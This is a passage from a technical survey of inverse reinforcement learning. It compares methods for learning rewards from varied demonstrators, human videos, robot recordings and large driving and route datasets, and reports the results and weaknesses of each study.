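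It could also reduce the penalty by dropping features that matter, so the result depends heavily on λ. Ovinnikov and colleagues say the right value varies strongly with the data and the environment, and they have no automatic way to find it. They considered training for whichever demonstrator the reward currently fits worst, but this can make the reward fit that person's quirks.

The method also assumes that everyone is doing the same task nearly optimally. If Ann slows down for cyclists and Ben doesn't, the method penalizes a reward for slowing down, just as it penalizes a preference for the left lane. And if every driver in the data exceeds the speed limit, speeding avoids the penalty and looks like part of the task.

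### What the penalty achieved

In a grid world, three groups of simulated experts took different routes from the bottom left corner to the top right. The groups gave 40, 10 and 1 demonstrations according to the text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to a caption. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to the demonstrated routes, while the reward learned with the penalty reflected all of them. In a second grid, five groups of experts gave 50 demonstrations each, all crossing from left to right, and the reward learned with the penalty rose to the right, towards the shared goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged both results by looking at maps of the rewards.

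The researchers tested transfer on simulated bodies that learn to move. They learned a reward by adversarial IRL from ten demonstrations, randomly altered the body's mass, and trained a new policy on the frozen reward. They also tried a smoothness penalty, which stops the reward from changing sharply between similar inputs and works without information about who gave which demonstration. The table shows the true reward the new policies earned.

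| Body | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

The invariance penalty improved on the unpenalised reward for all five bodies, but only when a new policy had to learn from the reward alone. It made no significant difference to the policies trained alongside the reward. On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty achieved at least four fifths of that improvement. The invariance penalty had a larger lead on the ant and the humanoid. Its lead was also usually larger when the researchers replaced this form of adversarial IRL with two related methods. With one of these methods, Walker2d scored 2,520 with the invariance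 penalty and 917 with the smoothness penalty.

The comparison somewhat favours the invariance penalty. The researchers tried combinations of the two penalties and kept the strengths that performed best for each body, choosing from up to twelve settings for the invariance version but only two for the smoothness version. Someone without the true reward could not select settings this way.

Every column in the table used the same demonstrations, so the improvement can't come from more diverse data. Knowing who gave each demonstration seems unlikely to explain it either. All ten demonstrations for each body came from one trained policy, with random noise added to about 30% of its actions, so the penalty had no differences in preference to reconcile. The penalty may have helped mainly by discouraging the reward from fitting chance features of particular trajectories.

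To find out, a researcher could record experts who have different preferences, then train once with the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled. If shuffling made no difference, the benefit would be ordinary protection against overfitting. Ovinnikov and colleagues did not run this test. Their explanation of how pooling misleads is convincing, but experts preferred different routes only in the experiments on the two grids. An earlier version of the work, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023), applied the same penalty to imitation and did not test learned rewards under changed dynamics.

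### Keeping the differences

A learner that knows who gave each demonstration can also model the differences instead of suppressing them. Chen and colleagues write the reward behind strategy i as

Rᵢ = R_task + αᵢR_styleᵢ

where everyone shares R_task. The equation alone doesn't separate the two parts. If getting home is worth 10 to both drivers, the 10 could be in the shared reward, or the shared reward could be zero and each style reward could contain its own 10. The training therefore penalises large style rewards, which makes it cheaper to store once whatever the strategies have in common.

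They tested this on a pole balanced on a cart, with 20 strategies such as leaning left or right, and on a one-legged hopper that either hopped or crawled. The shared reward's correlation with the true task reward was 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for the hopper, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for adversarial IRL on the pooled demonstrations. For the pole, the style rewards also matched the true preferences better than rewards learned from each strategy on its own (an average correlation of 0.78 against 0.64). This suggests that the other strategies' data improved each strategy's reward, even though the same data had been harmful when pooled.

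Ten people then guided a real robot arm through three kinds of table tennis stroke. The trained robot hit 83% of the balls. The shared reward averaged 1.476 for the participants' successful returns and 1.284 for copies that the researchers had edited into misses. But the participants had followed instructions about which stroke to play, so the labels were exact. Chen and colleagues also did not use the shared reward to train a policy in a new environment.

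Without labels, the learner has to infer the groups. Older methods usually do this while learning the rewards, by matching each demonstration to the reward that best explains it. Errors in the groups therefore make the rewards worse, and vice versa. CoMI-IRL, the method introduced in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026), groups the demonstrations before learning the rewards. It trains a network to summarise each trajectory so that similar behaviour gets similar summaries. It then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, splits the resulting graph into clusters without needing their number in advance, and learns a reward for each cluster.

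CoMI-IRL's clusters matched the true groups perfectly on three of five simulated bodies, each with three or six kinds of expert. It scored 0.78 and 0.84 out of 1 on the other two. Ess-InfoGAIL, which finds groups and rewards together, scored 0.90 on a pushing task when told the correct number of groups, six, but 0.74 when told three and 0.62 when told twelve.

Grouping the demonstrators correctly did not guarantee accurate rewards. The EPIC distance between two uncorrelated rewards is about 0.71. On four of the bodies, CoMI-IRL's best rewards were between 0.34 and 0.58 from the true ones, while those from the best version of Ess-InfoGAIL were between 0.62 and 0.68 away. On Hopper, the clusters were perfect, but the rewards were still 0.56 away. Grouping removes the conflict between demonstrators, but the usual ambiguity of IRL remains within each group, with fewer demonstrations to resolve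 it.

Grouping demonstrations too finely can produce rewards that are too narrow, as happened with the fifth body, an arm reaching for one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups, because for each target some demonstrations bent the elbow up and others bent it down. The true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target. A reward learned from elbow-up demonstrations penalised reaching the same target with the elbow down, and these narrow rewards were on average 0.71 from the true one, or roughly uncorrelated with it. When Mone and colleagues combined the two rewards for each target by taking whichever was higher, the distance fell to 0.54, so the variety in how experts reached the target was useful only after the two groups were recombined.

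Clustering by behaviour can also make the opposite mistake of grouping demonstrators who have different reasons for acting alike. A driver who keeps left out of habit and one who keeps left because his exit is there would fall into the same cluster, and the reward learned from that cluster would fail on a road with exits on the right.

Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, instead keep several ways of succeeding inside one reward. They point out that fitting a simple policy by maximum likelihood averages over routes, like the learner that chose the middle lane, while adversarial methods tend to settle on a single route and fail if something blocks it. Their method, V-IRL, builds the reward up in rounds:

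R(x) = log q₀(x) + φ₀(x) + φ₁(x) + …

x is a whole trajectory, and q₀ is a rough initial guess at how the experts behave. Each φ estimates how much more common x is among the demonstrations than the reward learned so far implies. If that reward accounts only for Ann's lane, the next round adds a large correction for Ben's.

They tested this on a path of five segments that could each go up or down. They learned the reward with a policy that could represent ten routes, then trained a second policy that could represent 25. Under V-IRL's reward, the second policy found good routes that the first had never used. Under a reward from a version of adversarial IRL that they had adapted for varied behaviour, it mostly found the old ones. These are toy problems, and V-IRL still gives a higher reward to routes that more demonstrators chose. It would keep Ben's lane available, but would give Ann's a higher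 reward because the data has 40 trips in her lane and 10 in his.

### When the learner misunderstands everyone

Even perfect labels don't help if the learner is wrong about how a person's choices follow from what she wants. Suppose a woman can take 1 point now or wait for a prize worth 3. She discounts rewards by a factor of 0.5 per step, but the learner assumes 0.9. When the prize is two steps away, it is worth only 0.75 to her now, so she takes the point. When it is one step away, it is worth 1.5, so she waits. The learner concludes from the first choice that the prize is worth less than 1/0.81, or 1.23, and from the second that it is worth more than 1/0.9, or 1.11.

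From two environments, the learner has narrowed the prize's value to between 1.11 and 1.23, when the correct value is 3. Trying longer delays doesn't help, because she takes the point every time and the learner only gets looser upper limits. Raising the immediate payment to 1.4 would expose the mistake. She would still wait one step for the prize, so the learner would have to conclude that it is worth more than 1.55, which contradicts the earlier upper limit of 1.23. But most IRL methods look for the best fit and would settle on a compromise without reporting the contradiction.

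*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, studies such errors in general. It proves that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to fall within a STARC distance of 0.5 of the true one, which is about the distance between unrelated rewards. The reason is potential shaping. Suppose a driver can go straight home or stop at a café first. Add 90 to the reward for driving to the café and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. If the driver's discount factor is γ = 0.90, the changes cancel, since 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, and she behaves the same under both rewards. With γ = 0.91, the changes make the café stop 1 point worse, and changes of 9,000 and 10,000 would make it 100 points worse. Because her behavior is the same under both rewards, a learner that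 assumes 0.91 infers the same reward in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

The same is true of the dynamics. On a slippery grid, moving right might take an agent straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it. If a demonstrator is used to a slippery grid and the learner assumes it isn't slippery, the learner may infer the opposite of what she wants.

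A wrong assumption about how randomly the person acts is much less serious when there is only one demonstrator, because it only rescales the learned reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In data pooled from several people, the same mistake could give an erratic person's preferences too little weight and a decisive person's too much. Skalse and Abate also found, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that methods that assume perfectly optimal behaviour tolerate no misspecification, while those that assume noisy choices tolerate many kinds.

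These are worst-case results, so a single strange reward is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might help, provided the true reward is not among them. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify both the person's biases and her reward from one set of behaviour.

### What imperfect behaviour gives away

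Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, argue that differences in skill and patience can help a learner that models them correctly, although they have looked like a nuisance so far. A biased demonstrator may act differently under rewards that would all lead an optimal demonstrator to act the same way, so its actions can reveal more about the reward.

Their clearest example is a simulated driver merging into traffic. The learner had four candidate rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four, and the learner's average log loss was 1.383, about the same as guessing among them (log 4 = 1.386). A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. With this driver, the log loss fell to 0.690, which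 corresponds to giving the true reward a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in small random worlds, where they simulated eight kinds of bias, including optimism, overconfidence about controlling chance events and several forms of short-sightedness. With 30 recorded choices, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some strength at which it revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, though too much bias usually revealed less. This agrees with the proofs above, in which a demonstrator who sometimes picks worse actions reveals far more than a perfect optimiser.

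The advantage disappears when the learner's model of the demonstrators is wrong. When the learner treated biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, in a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off, a short-sighted person walks to the small reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider the larger one. The learner concludes that she likes the small reward about as much as the larger one, or more.

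A learner given the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than one that assumed noise. This is compatible with the proof that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference, because Chan and colleagues tested a short list of modest rewards and measured average performance, while the proof allows rewards of any size, including ones like the café reward with its changes of 9,000 and 10,000. An approximate model of a person's biases may therefore be good enough in practice if there are sound reasons to exclude extreme rewards. All the people in the study were simulated, so it doesn't show how well anyone could identify the biases of a real demonstrator, who probably has several at once.

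The careful expert in the kitchen never had to choose between the counter and the bin, but someone in a hurry might leave cups on the counter. A learner that knows this person was rushing can infer that she prefers the counter to the bin, but one that mistakes her for another careful expert may conclude that cups belong on the counter.

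## Rewards learned from varied videos and robot data

Most of the learners described so far received each state as a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and the distance to a target. A robot that learns from video has only pixels. A video of a woman putting cups away doesn't record her actions in a form the robot could copy. It shows a hand instead of a gripper, and the camera angle and lighting may differ from those in the robot's kitchen. A learner can therefore pick up many more spurious features. But video is easy to get, because people have already filmed each other doing household tasks in thousands of rooms.

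### Do two clips show the same task?

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, turned this variety into a reward by training a network, DVD, on pairs of clips. Its output D is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the two clips are to show the same task. Training maximises the average of

log D(clip, another clip of the same task) + log(1 − D(clip, a clip of a different task))

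DVD compares two clips, either of which can show a person or a robot, so the network has to find what a hand and a gripper have in common when they close a drawer. A person sets the goal by supplying one video of the task. A second network predicts what the robot's camera would see after each of many possible sequences of actions. DVD scores how similar each predicted video is to the person's video, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

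The human clips came from a public collection of 220,837 videos showing 174 kinds of action. Chen and colleagues combined some of these clips with 120 recordings of a simulated arm for each of three tasks. They then tested the reward on three other tasks. They also trained a version for a real arm, with 80 recordings for each of two tasks, and tested it after replacing the filing cabinet in the scene with a toy kitchen.

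| Human videos added to the robot recordings | Simulated arm, new tasks | Real arm, new scene, known task | Real arm, new scene, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| 2 tasks (real arm) or 3 (simulated arm) | 42% | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 6 tasks | 44% | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 9 tasks | 55% | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 12 tasks | 46% | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

On the real arm, the reward learned from robot recordings alone hardly improved on random movement, which succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts at each task. When human videos of six tasks were added, the arm succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts. Adding more human tasks brought no further gain, though 20 attempts are too few to tell whether six tasks were really better than twelve. In simulated scenes with new colours, viewpoints and layouts, human videos also raised success by about 20 percentage points.

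These results are good evidence that human video helps, but weaker evidence that its variety does. Each human task added 853 to 3,170 videos, so the number of videos rose with the number of tasks. The researchers had also pretrained the video-processing part of DVD on the whole human collection, so even the version in the first row of the table had benefited from varied human video. The "new" tasks were new only to the part that compares clips.

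Human video alone was not enough. Concept2Robot, an earlier method that scores the robot's behaviour with a classifier trained only on the human videos, succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts on the real arm. DVD needed some robot data, but 20 recordings per task worked nearly as well as 120.

### Measuring progress across different bodies

DVD needs each clip labelled with its task, but *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) needs only a set of videos in which different bodies complete the same task. Its network φ turns each frame into a code of 32 numbers. Training matches a frame to the one with the most similar code in another video, then matches that frame back to the first video. For example, frame 40 of a video in which a hand lifts a cup might match frame 90 of a gripper's video, and the closest match to that frame in the hand's video might be frame 43. Training reduces the squared gap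 between the first and last frame numbers, here (43 − 40)² = 9, over many frames and pairs of videos. (The method actually blends several close matches, which makes the gap easier to minimise.) The gap stays small if frames at the same stage of the task have similar codes, whatever body is performing it.

The reward for a state s is then

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average code of the videos' final frames and κ sets the scale. The reward rises towards zero as the scene comes to look, in the network's code, like a finished task.

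Zakka and colleagues tested this in a flat simulated world where an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a zone. An agent with a long stick for a body could sweep up all three at once and took 48 steps on average, while one with a gripper usually moved them one at a time and took 111. The researchers used XIRL to learn a reward from 1,000 videos of each of three bodies, then used that reward to train a fourth body that was not in the videos. They did this for each of the four bodies in turn. The new body learned better with XIRL's reward than with three other rewards learned from the same videos. In some cases it learned faster than with the true reward, which arrived only at the end of each attempt. The researchers also used a reward learned from real videos of people to train a simulated arm to push an object, but they did not train a physical robot.

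The experiment shows that a reward can work for a body it was not learned from, but not how much the variety of bodies helped, because every method in the main comparison learned from three bodies.

XIRL also assumes that every video ends in success, as *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) points out. If some videos end with a cup on the floor, XIRL includes those final frames in the average that defines the goal. Even successful videos leave the reward unconstrained away from the demonstrated states, as in the earlier experiments on one task.

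Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, found that XIRL's rewards became much worse when the videos did not look like the robot's environment. They argued that the way to improve IRL from video was to use more diverse videos, and that the learner should discard appearance first. Their method, GraphIRL, runs an existing object detector on each frame and keeps only the corners of the box around each object and the distances between the boxes' centres. A network then combines information about every pair of objects, and the rest of the method follows XIRL. GraphIRL's designers decide in advance that the task is about where objects are in relation to one another, whereas TraIRL had to discover from state data that an ant's forward speed matters.

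The researchers learned rewards for three tasks, using 162 to 256 videos per task of people doing it with varied objects and positions. They trained policies on these rewards in simulation, then ran the policies on a real xArm robot. The table gives successes out of 15 attempts.

| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marker | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Push a cube to a goal | 4 | 9 | 7 |
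| Put a peg in a box | 1 | 8 | 9 |

GraphIRL was clearly better than XIRL and about as good as the hand-written reward. Its advantage on the pushing task was larger in simulation, with 83% success against 51% for the hand-written reward and 19% for XIRL. However, the simulator gave the reward exact object positions while the policies trained, which made the test easier. A robot learning directly in a real kitchen would have to cope with the detector's mistakes.

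Kumar and colleagues did not test their claim that diversity makes video valuable. They varied only the number of pushing videos, and success fell from 80% with all 198 videos to 67% with 49. GraphIRL therefore shows how a learner can tolerate varied videos, but not that varied videos produce a better reward. Discarding appearance also limits what the reward can detect. A chipped cup has the same box as an intact one, so no reward computed from boxes could distinguish them.

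### Reward models that take instructions in words

DVD needs a video of each new task, and XIRL and GraphIRL need a new set of videos. The reward models of 2025 and 2026 need only a sentence describing the task, such as "Put the box in the drawer and close it." Most start from a vision-language model, a network trained on huge amounts of images and text that can answer questions about a video. Researchers train it further on robot recordings to estimate how much of the instruction the robot has completed. This is not strictly IRL, because the model learns from progress labels, but transfer matters here too, since the model will have to score tasks, rooms and robots it has never seen.

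The models differ in what they learn to predict. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a whole recording from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), using 45,072 scored examples. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. It estimates progress at every frame and judges which of two recordings carries out the instruction better. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how many seconds remain until the task is finished, using about three million recorded segments totaling more than 7,000 hours. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a training set of 35 million samples, about 60% from real robots, 26% from videos of people and 13% from simulation. It argues that this variety of bodies makes the model focus on changes in the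 objects instead of how one robot moves.

The larger RoboReward model was off by an average of 0.67 points on the five-point scale for instructions absent from its training data. The vision-language model it was built from was off by 0.89, and the best of the other general models tested was off by 0.69. Errors varied widely between robots and scenes. RoboReward's error was 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot, enough to confuse a near success with a partial one. The test also separated the data by instruction, not by robot, so it measures transfer to new tasks better than transfer to new robots.

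Liang and colleagues built a harder test from recordings made at three universities, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. Three of the six bodies were also missing from Robometer's training data. Models rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a reversed one. Robometer scored about 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the better of the two RoboReward models, and RynnValue later scored 0.70. RynnValue's lead is uncertain because the average gives equal weight to six collections of very different sizes. On the largest, RynnValue scored 0.45 and Robometer 0.60.

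RynnValue also provides an example of a spurious feature. In a successful recording, later frames are nearly always closer to the goal, so a model can estimate the remaining time from a frame's position in the sequence without using the image. Huang and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the frames and sampling them at irregular intervals during training. Without the shuffling, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.16. Adding more kitchens to the training data would not have fixed this, because frame order tracks progress in every kitchen.

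### More tasks, more recordings or more failures?

Huang and colleagues ran the clearest available test of variety against quantity in learned rewards. They cut their training data to fractions between 1% and 75%, either by keeping every task but only that fraction of its recordings, or by keeping only that fraction of the tasks with all their recordings. At each fraction, the two versions had about the same number of recordings. They then measured how well each model predicted the remaining time on tasks absent from every training set.

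When they kept every task and varied the number of recordings, the error stopped falling after a small fraction of the recordings, but when they varied the number of tasks, it kept falling up to the full dataset. Both curves end at the same point, so a small share of the recordings spread over all the tasks must have been nearly as good as the whole dataset, and a small share of the tasks must have been much worse.

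Most of the earlier experiments lacked this comparison, but it has some weaknesses. A random tenth of the tasks also contains fewer rooms, objects and perhaps robots, so the result can't be credited to variety in goals alone. The researchers report curves without exact figures, and they did not train policies with the reduced models. The smallest fractions are also puzzling. If a task means a distinct instruction, the dataset has only about 14 segments per task, so keeping 1% of them would leave less than one segment per task.

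Other results suggest that variety in outcomes matters as much as variety in tasks. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few examples that should receive a low score. Lee and colleagues turned successful examples into failures in two ways. They paired videos with instructions that the videos do not fulfil, for example by changing the instruction for a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot to cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short before the task was finished. The table gives the smaller RoboReward model's average error with and without these examples. All the trained versions also used the "Real failures", a set of human-scored recordings from a single type of robot.

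| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on recordings from the robot with real failures |
|---|---|---|
| No robot training | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Successes and real failures | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

After training with real failures from one type of robot, the model could score that robot, but it was worse overall than before any robot training. The training data for the other robots contained only successes, so the model presumably learned to predict success for them. The created failures fixed this without new filming. They also added examples, so part of the improvement may come from having more data, but that alone wouldn't explain why the error on the robot with real failures hardly changed.

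Robometer's results support the same conclusion. It scored 0.55 on the ranking test when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's 45,000 examples, and 0.64 when they used their own million recordings. When they removed the failed attempts from the million, it scored 0.54. Using more than twenty times as many recordings therefore brought no visible gain unless they included failures, although sources containing failed or mixed attempts make up only about 13% of the dataset. The starting model mattered even more. A smaller network without the general training in images and language scored 0.01 on the same data, no better than guessing. Much of the variety that these rewards depend on may therefore come from internet data rather than robot recordings.

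### Whether the robots improved

A reward model can agree with human scores and still produce a bad policy, as Tien and colleagues found with their feeding and scratching robots. All three groups therefore used their models to train real robots on tasks outside the models' training data. In the experiments below, each robot started from an existing policy and improved it by trial and error, and each figure comes from 20 attempts per task.

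| Task | Starting policy | Learned reward | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | RoboReward 50% | Human reward 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | RoboReward 80% | Human reward 90% |
| One-stage task on a third robot setup | 20% | Robometer 85% | RoboReward 55% |
| Two-stage task on the same setup | 20% | Robometer 70% | RoboReward 20% |

The robots improved, and the more accurate reward models trained better policies. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model with an average error of 0.91 on RoboReward's test, raised success only to 10% on the monkey task and 45% on the drawer. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies it trained. RoboReward failed in the last two rows because it often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt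 early and reinforced the mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared RynnValue with Robometer on four tasks, including serving a steak with a spatula and moving a box with two arms. After training by trial and error, the robots succeeded 72.5% of the time with RynnValue, 52.5% with Robometer and 48.8% with no learned reward. When policies were trained only on existing recordings, the success rates were 82.5% with RynnValue, 63.8% with Robometer and 22.5% with no learned reward.

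In these tests, however, a person decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and the reward model only added potential shaping to guide the robot towards success. A flawed model could therefore slow learning but would not, in principle, give the robot a wrong goal. The experiment is evidence about how well the model guides learning. The RoboReward and Robometer experiments test a learned reward more strictly, because the model also decided what counted as success.

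Even those experiments test a reward less severely than training a new policy from scratch, which exposed many faulty rewards in simulation, because a policy that can already roughly grasp objects visits fewer strange states. Training also lasted only 6,000 to 10,000 steps, so faults that appear only in longer runs may not have shown up. Liang and colleagues did train new policies from scratch on two unseen tasks in simulation, using a version of Robometer trained only on simulated recordings. They learned two to four times as efficiently as policies rewarded only for success.

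Some faults remain because cameras cannot capture everything that matters. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no information about contact forces or how firmly the robot holds an object. Huang and colleagues met this problem when using RynnValue to remove poor segments from demonstrations. Average success across the four tasks rose from 35% to 42.5%, but success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to zero, probably because the model discarded useful segments in which the grip was hard to judge. *SARM2* (2026) also argues that general models without further training are too coarse to reward a robot at every step. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) addresses states away from the demonstrated route by giving the model a history of the attempt and training it on such states. Robots trained with it succeeded in 71 of 80 real insertion attempts.

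### Evidence from robot policies

Researchers have studied the value of varied data much more thoroughly for policies that imitate demonstrations than for rewards. The policy results do not apply directly to rewards, because a policy has to produce the right movement in a new room, while a reward only has to score the outcome. But the policy studies often separate kinds of variety that the reward studies mix together.

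Variety in environments seems to matter most. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) recommends demonstrating in as many environments as possible, with a different object in each. About 32 such pairs were generally enough for a policy to work in new rooms with new objects. With more than 16 environments, demonstrating with more objects in each one didn't help further. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that variety in scenes made policies more robust than variety in skills alone did.

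Variety in demonstrators can help too. *EgoVerse* (2026) raised the number of demonstrators from 4 to 12 while keeping the total at eight hours of first-person recordings. Predictions of how unfamiliar people would move improved in both tasks tested. This is compatible with the earlier finding that pooled demonstrators can mislead a reward learner, because people folding the same clothes differ mainly in how they move, while the drivers Ann and Ben preferred different lanes.

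Most of the evidence favours variety over quantity. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, concludes that variety often matters more for policies than the number of recordings. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a result from RT-1, a policy trained on many robot tasks, in which removing a quarter of the tasks, with only 3% of the data, hurt generalisation as much as cutting the dataset by up to 49%. But it also cites a 2026 study by Long and colleagues that fixed the total at 200,000 clips and found no consistent gain from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone.

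## Rewards learned from large records of human behaviour: routes, driving and text

Huang and colleagues could separate variety from quantity because they chose which recordings to remove from their training data. In large records of ordinary behaviour, such as trips logged by a navigation app, the variety depends on what people happened to do. Places with more kinds of road tend to have more drivers, so a reward learned from varied roads has usually been learned from more data too. Quality can also differ, for example if tall buildings interfere with position tracking or if a website that covers more subjects attracts weaker writers. If the broader dataset gives a better reward, the reason could be variety, quantity or quality.

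Researchers can still use such records to answer narrower questions. They can learn a reward from one region or subject and test it on another, which shows how much of the reward is specific to where or whom it was learned from. They can also compare equally large samples drawn from a few sources and from many, which separates the effect of diversity from that of quantity, though not from that of quality. Some of the studies below make the first comparison, but none of those that learn from demonstrations makes the second, so none isolates the effect of diversity.

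### Two hundred million road segments

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million training trips on a road network with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. Every segment has a reward of zero or less, which depends on features such as expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Negative rewards stop accumulating when the trip reaches its destination.

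Every new destination is formally a new task, but only the end point changes, and the learned rewards for the roads stay the same. A learned policy would need an entry for every combination of position and destination, about 4 × 10¹⁶ for this network. This is a practical reason to learn rewards instead of policies, although the learner never has to infer the destination because the app supplies it.

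Maximum-entropy IRL would add up the rewards of all possible routes to each destination, which is slow on a network this large. Barnes and colleagues do the full calculation only for the next H turns, and assume that drivers take the best route after that. Let v₀(s) be the total reward of the best route from s to the destination. The method then repeats

vₕ(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s,a) + vₕ₋₁(s′) )

for h = 1 to H. If two turns lead to routes with totals of −10 and −11, the model predicts that 73% of drivers take the better one. The updates to the reward work as in maximum-entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full calculation.

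Worldwide, the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6% of test trips. The fastest route matched on 38.9%, and the best route under a reward with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads matched on 42.8%. The relative improvement over the hand-tuned reward was about 16%. For mopeds and scooters it was 24%, but that figure covers only the nine cities where the researchers tested different versions of the reward. The table shows the results for cars in those cities.

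| Reward | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Separate learned correction for each road segment | 49.3% |
| Network and corrections together | 50.3% |

The network that used road features achieved less than half of the total improvement over the hand-tuned reward. The rest required learning a separate number for each road segment, and those numbers can't be used on other roads. Some of them correct the map instead of describing preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned number cancelled the resulting penalty. The test trips were on the same roads at later dates, so memorising individual segments improves the test results. All the trips came from people with navigation switched on. Many were probably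 following a route the app suggested, so a match between predicted and actual routes is weaker evidence of what drivers prefer.

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. The rewards were less accurate outside their own regions, which the researchers attribute to local preferences. Drivers in Cairo may well want different things from drivers in Cologne. But accuracy would also fall if the rewards had fitted local coincidences or errors in the local map. Telling these explanations apart would require learning a reward from many regions at once and testing it in a region left out of training.

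The researchers did not train a single global reward, so the study does not show whether one would beat the regional rewards. They suggest that sharing information between regions might add little, because demonstrations are plentiful and large regions did no better than small ones. That is a reasonable guess for regions with millions of trips, but their reasoning applies much less to a region with none, where a transferable reward would be most useful.

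### Driving in a new place

A reward for driving a car, unlike one for choosing its route, has to cover how closely to follow and when to merge. Most tests of such rewards stay within one city. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) used more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas to learn how to score possible trajectories, and their car then drove itself in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) describes a reward that changes with the traffic situation, trained and tested on different segments of one route through the centre of Hamburg.

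*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) comes closer to testing transfer between places. The researchers learned rewards from cars merging at roundabouts, then used them to predict merges on roads with other layouts. When other cars affected the merge, the new method's average error rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres. When no other car was involved, it rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres. Guided cost learning did far worse, and its error without other cars rose from 3.73 to 46.70 metres. The choice of method therefore made a large difference even with the same demonstrations, but the researchers did not vary how many kinds of junction the demonstrations covered.

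It is hard to find tests that take a reward inferred from one city's drivers and use it in another city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that policies from Singapore improved substantially in Boston and Pittsburgh after further training there with the same reward function. This suggests that one reward can suit several cities. But the paper tested how policies adapt, so it doesn't show that a reward inferred from Singapore's drivers would have been good enough.

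### A judge that looks for the expert

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) points out that the dynamics are known and deterministic, since each action only adds text. The dynamics are therefore the same for every question, which removes one of the main reasons learned rewards fail elsewhere. The subject, the difficulty or the model that is learning can still change.

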